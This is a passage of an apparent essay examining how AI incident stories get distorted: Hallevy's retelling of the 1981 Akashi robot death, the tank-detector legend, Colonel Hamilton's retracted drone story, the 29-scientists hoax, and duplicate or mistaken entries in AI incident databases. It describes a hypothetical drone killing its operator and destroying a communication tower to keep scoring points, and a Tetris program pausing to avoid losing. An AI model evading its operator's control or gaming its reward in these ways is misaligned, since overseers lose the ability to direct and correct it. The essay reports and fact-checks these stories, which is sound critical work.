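| What Urada was doing | Repairing equipment in a prohibited area | Working nearby | A blameless victim, and no human cause |
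| What happened next | The factory removed the robot | It resumed its duties | A motive, now satisfied |

Some of the differences are harmless. Kawasaki does make motorcycles, and the arm may well have been hydraulic. Hallevy's omissions matter more. Without the barrier, the repair and the switch, the only explanation left for the arm's movement is the robot's reasoning. Hallevy's version therefore doesn't raise the questions a court looking into the real accident would have asked, which are why the power was on, why the link could restart an arm with a man within its reach, and who had trained him.

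It is hard to say where the threat and the calculation came from. The first press coverage was lurid, with headlines about the robot stabbing Urada, and by early 1982 an American magazine item had wrongly placed his death in a Tokyo car factory. A London newspaper reported that a robot in a Japanese car factory had gone berserk and killed a man, which may have been the same accident. Hallevy's robot, however, is in control of its actions. None of these 1980s accounts mentions a threat, a mission or a calculation.

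The closest match is a hypothetical in Hallevy's own article, in which an automatic pilot is flying a plane when the human pilot sees a storm and tries to turn back. The automatic pilot treats this as a threat to the mission and kills the pilot. The article attributes the same reasoning to the factory robot, in nearly the same words. Perhaps Hallevy applied the hypothetical's reasoning to the accident, or perhaps an earlier writer had already embellished the accident. The detail that the robot resumed its duties could have come from a different death. This is only a guess, but details often move from one story to another, and after a machine killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in 1979, it reportedly went on working for half an hour before his colleagues found him.

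### Later retellings

A later law article published in Nigeria follows Hallevy's wording closely, including the robot's error, but then calls the death a cold-blooded, premeditated murder. VentureBeat's *Robots can kill, but can they murder?* (2017) restores Urada's name but drops the word "erroneously", saying that an AI robot identified him as a threat "for some reason". The AI Incident Database has a copy of this article filed under the 2015 death of a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany, which the article also describes. A reader who finds the Urada paragraph there could easily mistake it for a checked record.

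Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, and Davi Ottenheimer repeated the story in their Atlantic essay *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023). They credit it to Hallevy, so a reader can trace it. They also write that Urada "obstructed its path", which sounds more like a collision than an execution. They want governments to regulate the companies that make and use robots, and the true version would have supported that aim better, since Japan wrote new rules because of the accident. It would also have fit better with their later worry that AI-controlled robots are starting to go beyond accidental killing and "decide" to kill, because if Hallevy's account were right, a robot had already done that in 1981.

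Other writers describe the death accurately but do not point out that Hallevy's version is wrong. HowStuffWorks' *First killer robot was around back in 1979* explains that the arm failed to sense Urada and accidentally pushed him to his death. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written in Blood* describes most industrial robots as simple machines that carry out their programmed movements regardless of what is in the way. Hale comes closest to a correction. He gives the accidental version first, then quotes Hallevy's and calls it sensational, but he does not tell readers which to believe.

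A story can also get several facts wrong without misleading readers about fault. *The Day the Silence of Steel Was Broken* (2025), a post on a Japanese blog, dates the accident to December, gives the victim's age as 35 and describes the arm striking his head. But it attributes the accident to a failure to shut off the power completely, poor inspection procedures and inadequate training. A juror who believed this account would divide the fault much as a juror with the correct facts would. A juror who believed Hallevy's account might not consider training at all.

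### Whether Hallevy's argument needs the story

Hallevy proposes three ways criminal law could deal with harm done by an AI system. In the first, a person who uses the system to commit a crime is the criminal, as if he had sent a small child to steal for him. In the second, the programmer or user is liable for a crime they did not intend but should have foreseen as a natural and probable consequence of what they did. In the third, the system itself is guilty because its own conduct and mental state satisfy the definition of the offence.

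The real accident does not fit the first model, since nobody wanted Urada dead. It comes closest to the second, because a factory manager could have foreseen that repairmen would come within reach of the arms, but ordinary negligence law already covers that. It does not fit the third model at all. Hallevy sets a low bar for awareness. In a 2013 remark that The Hustle quotes, he described it as "the capability of absorbing sensual data and processing it" to create an internal image. But as far as anyone knows, the robot had no data about Urada to absorb. The Akashi robot was a mere tool by the standard in the abstract of Hallevy's *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, which says that as long as people used robots that way, they were not really different from screwdrivers or telephones.

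Hallevy's general argument survives this because it is about definitions and does not depend on what happened in Japan. Roughly, he argues that criminal law defines intention and knowledge by what a mind does with information, that some machines do or will do the same things with information, and that those machines can therefore commit crimes unless legislators change the definitions. According to a review of his 2013 book, *When Robots Kill*, he says this would need no major change in legal theory, even if no machine ever fully imitates a human mind. In the preface to a later book, he suggests that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on technological systems yet, but says that under the existing definitions "this odd consequence is inevitable". This suggests he is partly warning lawyers about their own definitions.

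Without the anecdote, Hallevy can no longer claim that this has already happened. The second step of his argument then needs another example, one in which a machine actually detected a person and acted on what it detected. Such examples are much easier to find among today's AI systems than among the factory robots of 1981, so a defense of Hallevy should start there and drop the anecdote.

Critics mostly attack other parts of Hallevy's argument. The chapter *Forms of Robot Liability* holds that when a robot malfunctions because of inadequate programming or testing, holding the responsible person liable, civilly or even criminally, can be an adequate answer, provided that person can be identified. Hallevy's defenders can fairly reply that identifying that person is the difficulty, since a system with many contributors may leave nobody clearly at fault. But the Akashi accident does not illustrate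 this problem, because it was clear who owned the robot, who employed Urada and who was supposed to keep the area safe.

*Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, a 2021 article in the Australian *Bar News*, asks whether criminal law for AI is necessary at all, given that criminal law exists to preserve social order and the threat of punishment is meant to give people a reason to obey. A threat only works on something that can take it into account, which the real robot could not do. Hallevy's robot, which weighs up the most efficient way to complete its mission, perhaps could, so the invented details make punishment look more sensible than it would have been.

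Hallevy answers such doubts by comparing robots to corporations, which are not human but can commit crimes and have certain rights in return, as he writes in an email quoted in Hot Air's *When robots break the law* (2015). The comparison shows that the law can punish something without a body or a brain. But it is weaker than it looks, because a corporation acts through people who can fear a fine, and it has money to pay one. A robot has no such people, and it would have money only if the law first gave it property. That money would have to come from its maker or owner, from whom victims would seek damages under tort law anyway.

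The anecdote encourages what Shimon Whiteson, an Oxford computer scientist interviewed by HowStuffWorks, calls the "anthropomorphic fallacy", the assumption that a machine as intelligent as a human must also want what humans want, such as to survive. He thinks the more serious danger is that what programmers tell a machine to do may differ from what they mean. A machine that killed because its instructions were badly specified would raise the question of who wrote them. The Hustle makes a similar point about the accidents it collected, in which the robots were generally too stupid to avoid people.

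### Robert Williams and the ten million dollars

Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot* lists Robert Williams, 25, who died on 25 January 1979 at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The plant stored its castings in tall racks, and a five-storey machine fetched them using one-ton carts with mechanical arms. According to trial testimony, the machine seemed to be giving wrong counts of the parts on the shelves, so someone asked Williams to climb up and get parts himself. While he was on the rack, an arm hit him in the head. This account comes from *Family of robot victim wins suit*, an Associated Press report in The Michigan Daily (1983).

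Hale also attributes a mistaken judgment to the machine in this death, writing that it had misidentified Williams as an object it needed to move. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the family complained that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn workers that it was coming. A machine with no way to detect people could not have misidentified Williams. Hale's error is much smaller than Hallevy's, but it also shifts attention from a missing safety device to a mistake by the robot.

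Writers disagree about how the lawsuit ended. HowStuffWorks reports that the family won $10 million, while Hale says the payout rose to $15 million in 1984. The Hustle reports a $10 million award followed by a settlement in which the manufacturer, Litton Industries, did not admit negligence. The best evidence is the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), which records that a jury awarded $10 million and that Litton "settled for less". The mistake is to treat the award as the amount Litton paid. Newspapers did report $15 million in January 1984, possibly because a judge had added interest, but the opinion does not mention that figure. The size of the settlement is not public. Accounts of the Liebeck case often leave out its ending too.

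Litton wanted Ford to reimburse it, arguing that Ford had promised to train its workers properly and to keep them out of the storage area unless a lock-out system was on. The court did not decide whether Ford had broken those promises, because Michigan's workers' compensation law protected Ford from liability for damages to an injured employee, and therefore from Litton's claim for a share of the cost. Litton could have recovered only if Ford had expressly agreed in the contract to cover such losses, or if Litton had been liable purely for someone else's fault.

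As a result, the developer paid and the deployer did not, although the deployer may have been partly to blame. The rule still matters for AI systems that injure people at work. A company that buys such a system may be immune from its own employees' lawsuits, so the employees will sue the developer, which can be left paying for the buyer's carelessness as well as its own. Developers can protect themselves by writing a clear indemnity clause into the contract, but they would have no reason to think of it if all they knew about the Williams case was that a robot killed a man and a jury awarded $10 million.

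## Hypotheticals and hoaxes retold as AI incidents

A man did die at Akashi, although writers later attributed a motive to the machine. The events described in three other popular stories about AI probably never happened. One story seems to have started as a remark at a conference, another as a thought experiment that an officer described as a test, and the third as a claim in a lecture about aliens.

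### The neural network and the tanks

A neural network learns to classify things from examples that people have labelled. A training program adjusts the numbers inside the network until its answers match the labels. In the story, the US Army wants a network that can spot tanks hiding among trees. Researchers train one on half of their photographs, and it makes no mistakes on the other half. When the Army tries it on new photographs, it does no better than chance. Someone then notices that the researchers took all the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

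In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern collected about two dozen versions of the story after years of failing to find a primary source. The versions differ in almost every detail. They are set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the 1991 Gulf War, and the tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. The network relies on clouds, shadow angles, trees, or a difference in how a laboratory developed two rolls of film. One man remembers hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a network.

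Some of these differences would matter to a court. In the version told by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, the researchers discover their mistake within hours. In another, the system fails during a demonstration for the military. In a 2002 lecture at Rice University, unmanned tanks in a field test start "firing like crazy" whenever the sky is hazy. A developer has probably been negligent if the network was put in charge of a gun, but has only wasted some money if a customer caught the error in testing.

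The most likely origin of the tank story is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email that Gwern reproduces, Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker described a network that could detect tanks in pictures. Fredkin said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

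Gwern thinks the speaker was presenting work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who developed a system for finding tanks in aerial photographs in 1962 and 1963. Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would explain why nobody published an answer to Fredkin. If Gwern is right, the punchline is also doubtful, because a related report from 1962 describes a processing step that removed differences in overall brightness. In Gwern's reconstruction, people who heard Fredkin's remark repeated it as a real event, and later tellers made up details to complete the story, such as how the Army found out.

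The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, then gave the story its most influential form. *Detecting Tanks* (Kaufman, 2015) compares two texts that Dreyfus published in 1992. An article he wrote with his brother Stuart introduces the story as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the neural-network approach to AI). A nearly identical passage in Dreyfus's own book omits the words "the legend of".

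Gwern's account is plausible but rests on one man's memory. Fredkin named neither the speaker nor the year, so the link to Kanal and Randall is an inference. Gwern also describes Fredkin's remark as a question, whereas Fredkin remembered saying that the difference was obvious. If he could see it in the pictures, the flaw in the photographs was real, but nobody established whether the network relied on it. Fredkin's memory gets slight support from Gwern's collection, where the versions from 1992 to 1997 that mention the weather put the tanks in sunshine, as he did, and versions with the tanks under cloud first appear in 1998. But the choice is only between sun and cloud, so the match could easily be chance.

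The story has lasted because the problem it describes is real. A model can learn any feature that happens to separate its training examples, even one its makers don't care about. Minsky told another story, about a friend in Italy whose machine could distinguish Bach's chorales from those of music students. Minsky said he had looked through the scores and noticed that the two sets differed in the notes printed in one corner of the page. Listeners who wonder whether networks make this kind of mistake soon find out that they do, and then have little reason to ask whether this one did. Even people who doubted the story have repeated it. Neil Fraser, a programmer who put a version online in 1998, wrote that it "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter". The tank story also has an entry in an incident database.

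Gwern answers that real examples are available and that the legend exaggerates the danger. Developers now commonly train image-recognition systems on brightened and darkened copies of each picture, and on very large collections by many photographers, so a network is much less likely to rely on the weather in the pictures. But real examples can also be distorted in retelling. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a network to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would notice the fault. An article published the following year presented the fault as accidental.

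### The drone that attacked its operator

Gwern would rather people worried about AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. A story of that kind became news in 2023, after Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a conference in London. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) quoted his description of a drone that earned points in a simulation for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. In his account, a human operator had the final say and sometimes told it not to attack. This deprived the drone of points, so it killed the operator. When the trainers took points away for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

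No such test had taken place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) traces the claim from the conference summary to a screenshot on Twitter. The news site Vice logged its changes to its article, *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, but gave no time zone. These sources, along with the first report in the Guardian (2023) and a notice from the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society (2023), make it possible to date most of the steps.

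| Date in 2023 | Version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 May | Hamilton's talk | He left out that the story was hypothetical and came from outside the military, and said "We were training it in simulation" |
| After the talk | Robinson and Bridgewater's summary | They called it "one simulated test", under a heading about Skynet, the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films |
| Around 1 June | A tweet, shared hundreds of times | The writer dropped the simulation, which only the attached screenshot mentioned |
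| 1 June | First reports in Vice and the Guardian | Vice's headline had "Kills" without quotation marks; the Guardian described a test "staged by the US military" |
| 1 June, 8:37 p.m. | Vice, first change | Editors put "kills" in quotation marks and explained that nobody had died |
| 2 June, 12:55 a.m. | Vice, second change | Editors added the Air Force's denial |
| 2 June | Notice from the Royal Aeronautical Society | Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and restored the missing facts |
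| 2 June, 7:30 a.m. | Vice, third change | Editors rewrote the story around Hamilton's admission |

Hamilton himself seems to have made the most important omission, by not saying that the Air Force had never run the simulation. Journalists could have learned this sooner by asking the Air Force before publishing. If the quotation is accurate, listeners had good reason to think the simulation was real, although an Air Force spokesperson put the fault on the audience by saying that people had taken his comments out of context. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reports that extracts from the summary spread on Twitter and the comments then went viral.

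The correction came within about a day of the first headlines, much faster than in the Grazinski legend, but it did not reach everyone. On 2 June the Indian site Firstpost published Das's *Rogue Weapon* (2023), which described the drone as a real aircraft whose moves would have killed the operator if it had carried live ammunition. Late that afternoon, Harker's *AI controlled military drone 'kills' its human operator in simulation test* (2023) kept the killing in the headline and put the military's denial underneath. The fact-checking site SeeCheck found that the Serbian public broadcaster had reported the simulation as a real one. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* added a new motive, similar to that of Hallevy's factory robot, by saying that the drone thought it "more efficient" to remove the operator than to wait for approval.

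The original story also circulated on social media. Dillard (2023), in *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation*, found an Instagram post on 6 June that still showed Vice's old headline, four days after Vice had replaced it. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*, rated as false an Instagram video in which a YouTuber said that the drone "had a mind of its own".

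Hamilton was the only source for the test, and he withdrew his claim. Channel 4 reasonably concluded that there was no evidence that the test had happened and strong evidence that it had not. Some doubt remains, because the Air Force had an obvious interest in denying the story and Full Fact could not check every simulation the military had run. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator…* also pointed out that press officers at headquarters might not know about an obscure virtual test at the Florida base where Hamilton worked. Nobody seems to have found out where the thought experiment came from, beyond the description "outside the military".

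### The twenty-nine scientists

Snopes traced the story of the robot massacre to a talk that Linda Moulton Howe, a journalist who writes about UFOs, gave in Los Angeles in February 2018. Howe said that on 26 August 2017 she had taken a phone call from a former Marine who did contract work for American intelligence agencies. He told her that four military robots at a top Japanese robotics company had shot 29 people in a laboratory that week. He said the workers switched off two of the robots and took a third apart, but the fourth connected to a satellite and began downloading instructions for rebuilding itself.

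Howe did not name her source, the company or any of the dead. In another telling, she said that the Marine had not seen the killings himself and had only come across the information in his work, so her audience was hearing it third hand. Her caller also excused the lack of evidence by saying "you're never going to hear about this in the news", which would lead anyone who believed it to take the absence of news coverage as confirmation.

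The lack of records of the 29 researchers' deaths is better read as evidence against the story. One repairman's death at Akashi left plenty of records, although the details took five months to come out. Twenty-nine dead researchers would also have left families, colleagues and unfinished work behind, yet fact-checkers had still found no trace of them more than five years later.

The talk lasted an hour and was mostly about aliens. At the end, Howe wondered whether human beings might be somebody else's androids. The clip that went viral in December 2018 contained only the part about robots, so viewers did not see the rest of the talk, which was the best reason to doubt Howe. The anthropologist Beth Singler followed the clip as it spread and reports in *29 Scientists* (2018) that the details hardly varied from post to post, except that a caption added to the video moved the massacre to South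 Korea. The tank legend changed constantly because people retold it from memory, whereas people spread Howe's claim by sharing a recording. Other posts made the claim look like journalism. Truth or Fiction found that on 15 December a Facebook user shared what appeared to be a screenshot of a news article.

The video had more than 5.6 million views by the time of Katzowitz's *Conspiracy theory involving robots killing scientists goes viral*. Fact-checkers returned to the story in Lead Stories' *Robots Did NOT Kill 29 Scientists In Japan* (2022) and Reuters' *No evidence that four AI robots killed 29 scientists in Japan* (2023). In March 2023, PolitiFact checked a version with nearly 5,000 shares. These numbers don't measure how many people believed the story, and Singler saw posts from people who dismissed it as well as from believers.

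Singler reads the story as a moral tale like *Frankenstein*, in which scientists die of their own pride after ignoring warnings from famous Westerners. Howe used clips and quotations from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in her talk. Singler also sees a stereotype about the Japanese being too fond of robots. On Singler's reading, the scientists are to blame for their own deaths. However, Howe's source also accused the company of hiding the killings because it had "too much to lose", and a listener who noticed this accusation would blame the employer.

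### Whether a false story can illustrate a real risk

Hamilton retracted his claim but defended its point. He told the Royal Aeronautical Society that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to in order to see that this was "a plausible outcome". He added that the example, though hypothetical, illustrated real challenges.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about military AI, told DefenseScoop in *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023) that Hamilton's drone story was a good thought experiment, because AI systems sometimes do surprising things. He cited a real program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before it would have lost. The program had found a way around its scoring system, which is roughly what Hamilton's drone does. But Scharre also said that such programs rarely understand their situation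 well enough to turn on the person in charge. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, said he did not think the story could have happened as Hamilton described.

The story makes sense only if the imaginary drone may fire unless someone tells it to stop. If it needed the operator's approval to fire, killing the operator would gain it nothing, and destroying the tower would only cut it off from that approval. The simulation's developers would also have had to make it possible for the drone to destroy the operator and the tower. The War Zone asked similar questions, including why the developers had used a points penalty when they could have made such attacks impossible. In a real accident, these design choices would be central to the case against the developer. Hamilton's version mentions the scoring but omits the rest, so the drone's cunning gets most of the attention.

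Hamilton's argument justifies telling such stories only under fairly narrow conditions. The speaker has to say that the story is hypothetical and conclude only that something could happen, and there has to be independent evidence that systems can fail in that way. Showing that a failure could happen is enough to justify a good deal of policy, such as a rule that an armed drone must hold its fire when it loses contact with its operator, even if no operator has been killed. The tank story can meet these conditions if its teller labels it as a legend, though a real case would be better evidence. Howe's story of the 29 scientists cannot meet them, and it adds nothing to the other evidence available to people who worry about armed robots.

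Liability arguments often need more than a hypothetical, because they tend to be about what has happened and who should have paid for it. Foreseeability is the least clear case. The earlier crash helped Charles Bigbee's case because it was real, and an invented one would have been worthless. Yet a hypothetical can also put people on notice. A company that sold a drone with Hamilton's scoring system could hardly claim now that nobody had imagined the danger. The tank legend may be even better notice, since lecturers have told it to students for decades. A developer who tests a product only on pictures from the same batch as its training data has ignored a standard warning, even though the story behind it is probably false. But a hypothetical cannot show how likely the harm is, which affects how much a careful company should spend on preventing it.

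Other arguments fail without a real event. The claim that courts leave victims of AI without compensation needs actual uncompensated victims, and the claim that lawsuits are ruining developers needs actual lawsuits. Similarly, a company defending itself before a jury might argue that drones are known to attack their operators whatever their makers do. It would have to show that a drone had done so despite reasonable precautions, and Hamilton's drone did so only in a hypothetical scenario.

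Some people defend a story as plausible only after they learn that the event did not happen. Shanahan said that people who already distrusted the military responded to the retraction by thinking that "it could have happened", and that the correction made no difference to them. Officials can also draw too much from the story. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging technology office, said that the thought experiment "should increase confidence" in the department's ability to develop AI safely. The thought experiment is some evidence that one officer had considered the problem, but it is not evidence that the department's drones have a safeguard against it.

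## Fact-check records and AI incident databases

Fact-checks and incident databases might both help a reader who hears that a drone killed its operator. Fact-checkers investigate one claim and publish a verdict. Database editors gather reports of many AI failures and file them by event, mostly without investigating whether the reports are right. A database entry has a number, a date and a neat statement of who harmed whom, so a reader can easily mistake it for a verdict.

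### How a fact-check is made

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, traced the drone story back to Hamilton's talk and looked for what the Air Force had said about it. It published its check on 2 June 2023, when it had Hamilton's retraction and an Air Force denial reported by other outlets. Three days later it added a direct answer from an Air Force spokesperson.

Full Fact gave a cautious verdict, reporting that the Air Force had denied the story, and wrote further down that there was no evidence the incident had happened as described. PolitiFact rated a version of the same story false. Both verdicts are defensible, but a count of "false" verdicts would include only PolitiFact's.

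A good fact-check can establish that a claim was circulating by a certain date, where it came from, and what the people closest to the event say about it, but not how many people believed it. A collection of checks can't establish how common distortion is, because fact-checkers tend to pick claims that are spreading and look doubtful, and several organisations may pick the same one. At least seven checks from 2023 concern only two stories, the drone and the 29 scientists in Japan.

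### What gets into the databases

Researchers mostly use three databases. People submit and edit the reports in the AI Incident Database. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs an automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent public repository. In 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). AIAAIC had 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

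The AI Incident Database has the most detailed rules, which Atherton and McGregor (2026) revised in October in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. They define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. An editor has to find a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between them, harm or a credible near miss, and at least one source that supports the essentials. The causal test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

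That test resembles the first half of causation in a negligence claim. It leaves out whether anybody was careless and whether the link was direct enough. An entry that names a company as developer therefore falls far short of showing that the company should pay. Atherton and McGregor warn that "implicated" does not mean the developer acted unlawfully.

The word "alleged" also matters because the editors record public allegations and do "not independently adjudicate every factual claim", so a false allegation can enter the database if a decent source reports it. The rules presumptively exclude "thought experiments, forecasts, and speculative scenarios without an event", which would keep out Hamilton's drone story now that he has withdrawn the claim. A weakness that nobody has exploited, or a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, goes into a separate class of "issues". McGregor, Paeth and Lam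 (2022) explained in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that a backlog of such reports had built up because the definition of an incident was too "eventy" to admit them.

Editors add later articles, lawsuits and recalls to the existing record of an event. The database held 6,173 reports in May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*), or about four for each incident. A separate accident with the same system, similar causes and similar harm can count as a "variant" of the first. If later reporting undermines the story, editors should revise the record. If nobody can still support the claim that AI was involved, the record "may need to be reclassified or removed".

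Under the rules, however, editors should not alter the stored text of a report. This is sensible for an archive, but it means the VentureBeat article filed under the Volkswagen death will keep its mistaken account of the Urada accident. Editors could warn readers in the optional note field.

The OECD's monitor works without a human editor at each step. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day groups them into events. Language models then label each article in the AI-related events as an incident (harm occurred), a hazard (harm could plausibly occur) or unrelated news, and each event takes the most common label among its articles. Another model writes the event's title and summary from three articles, and compares the event with the ten most similar ones on file to decide whether to merge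 them.

This procedure could easily preserve a distorted story. Every article has one vote, so five outlets that copied an early version would outvote one that called the Air Force. The model writes the summary when the event enters the monitor, and the methodology describes no procedure for correcting or removing it afterwards. The monitor collects articles on an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later ones "are likely to be misclassified as a separate event". A correction published in the second week might therefore be recorded as a second incident. The OECD also says it does not independently verify the accuracy of the news it collects.

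AIAAIC has the broadest scope of the incident databases, covering controversies as well as incidents. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began in 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. Anyone can submit an entry, and someone reviews it before publication, as Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found when they submitted one. In 2024, the front sheet of AIAAIC's repository listed a contact for complaints. Agarwal and Nene examined six entries and thought three might not be incidents, depending on the definition. One was about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions. Even if that story is true, including it in a total of AI harms changes what the total measures.

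### The tank detector as Incident 29

The tank detector legend is incident 29 in the AI Incident Database, although the people who first collected incidents for the database had decided to leave out hypothetical results. The description in its entry, *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*, calls it "a potentially apocryphal story", but the fields below present it much like any other accident. In July 2026 they still listed the United States Government as the alleged developer, deployer and victim.

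The entry dates the incident to 20 September 2011, but no version of the story is set then. The first attached report, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, is an essay that casts doubt on the event. It is also dated 2011, so someone probably entered the essay's date as the event's. The stored copy of the essay consists largely of retellings, several of which present the story as fact. A second report, from a discussion of AI disaster stories, describes a simulation of food and water supplies on a spacecraft.

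The classification is worse, because a program has filed the entry under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", with the AI as the main cause. Even if the legend were true, the network would have had no goal of its own. It would have learned from badly chosen photographs, and the people who chose them would be responsible. Outside contributors, not the editors, supply such classifications and are responsible for them, but a researcher who uses the data to count cases of AI pursuing its own goals will include this one.

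The editors have doubted the tank story since at least 2022. The AI Incident Database (2022) listed six incidents it had downgraded to issues and explained why. One was a set of Christmas carols written by a neural network, which "was designed to be humorous and is in fact humorous". The same list named the tank story as a candidate for downgrading because it "may be apocryphal". Four years later, the database still classed it as an incident. The story should fail the first test in the current rules, since nobody can identify an event. The delay looks like a backlog, because the rules tell editors to clean up old records in planned projects and not whenever they notice a fault.

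### Three entries for the Minab school

On 28 February 2026 a missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, during the American and Israeli war on the country. The OECD's AI incident monitor has at least two entries for the strike, and probably three.

| Entry | Date in the monitor | Death toll | What the summary blames |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) | 13 March | Over 175 | Recommendations by Project Maven, a system from the company Palantir |
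| OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) | 18 March | 165–180 | A military AI system, "reportedly Claude", made by Anthropic |
| OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026) | 2 May | Over 160 | A target recognition error; no company named |

The second entry is dated five days after the first, just outside the four-day window. Adding up the deaths would overstate the toll about threefold. The summaries also give different causes, which is more serious for a debate about liability because the causes point to different defendants. According to the second summary, the AI "caused a fatal targeting error", but the summary also mentions outdated data and maps, which people are supposed to keep current.

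The cause of the strike is still in dispute. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part Claude had played, if any. The claim that AI contributed to the strike may well turn out to be right, but no one has established that AI caused it, and saying so takes attention away from the officers who approved the target.

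### Duplicates and missing harms

Mengesha and colleagues measured how much such errors can inflate a count. They searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, which looks like a nearly tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and "composite narratives" (articles about a general pattern with no single event behind them), 1 individual case was left for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

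The AI Incident Database had fewer duplicates. It had 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, of which six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were composites. A language model estimated that these entries described 2 harmful conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two composites, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

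The ratio of 77 to 3 is probably close to a worst case. Deaths linked to chatbots led to lawsuits that newspapers covered for months, and each new article could be recorded as a separate incident. Sean McGregor, a co-author of the paper, also founded the AI Incident Database, so he has some interest in a finding that the rival monitor has more duplicates. However, the OECD's own account of its four-day window predicts the same result. For comparison, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidates, or 19%.

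Mengesha and colleagues also found that the databases miss nearly all of this harm. From OpenAI's figures and estimates of chatbot use, they calculated that chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of Americans' conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of these conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to a third. The estimate is rough, since it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. Still, a legislator who relied on the 77 entries would have overestimated the number of separate reported cases and the speed of the increase, and vastly underestimated how often chatbots respond badly.

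*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) analysed 9,705 entries from the three databases without removing duplicates. It represents each entry by a single article and acknowledges that the same event may appear in more than one database. Its results mostly reflect the OECD's monitor, which supplied 7,027 of the entries.

Much of what enters AI incident databases depends on what the news covers and which newspapers are used as sources. *RiskNet* (2026) sampled 2,000 news reports about AI and found that 600 concerned risk, but only 193 of those described a concrete event. The rest discussed dangers in general, and a program that confuses the two will record opinion pieces as incidents. Agarwal and Nene found that in May 2024 four named people had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents, and that its most common sources were the Guardian, the Verge and the New York Times.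 One of the four, Daniel Atherton, now co-writes the database's rules. The United States accounted for 47% of AIAAIC's entries.

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cautions that the AI Incident Database favours surprising stories and English-language media, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, finds large, English-speaking companies and institutions over-represented. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, every account came from a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and none from a child. When a child slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot, there is rarely an event to report. Such an injury is also hard to sue over, so the people with the weakest legal claims may also be the least likely to appear in incident anecdotes.

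### Nine checked stories

Each story below has a record of being examined by a fact-checker, court, editor or reporter. The selection is meant to include every kind of distortion, plus two alarming stories that proved true. It is not a random sample, so the proportions in the table are not meaningful.

| Story as told | Kind | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Robots shot 29 scientists in Japan | Invented | Reuters found no evidence for it |
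| A court ruled for the Varghese family against China Southern Airlines | Invented by a chatbot | No such case existed |
| A lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement | Invented by a chatbot | The real lawsuit did not |
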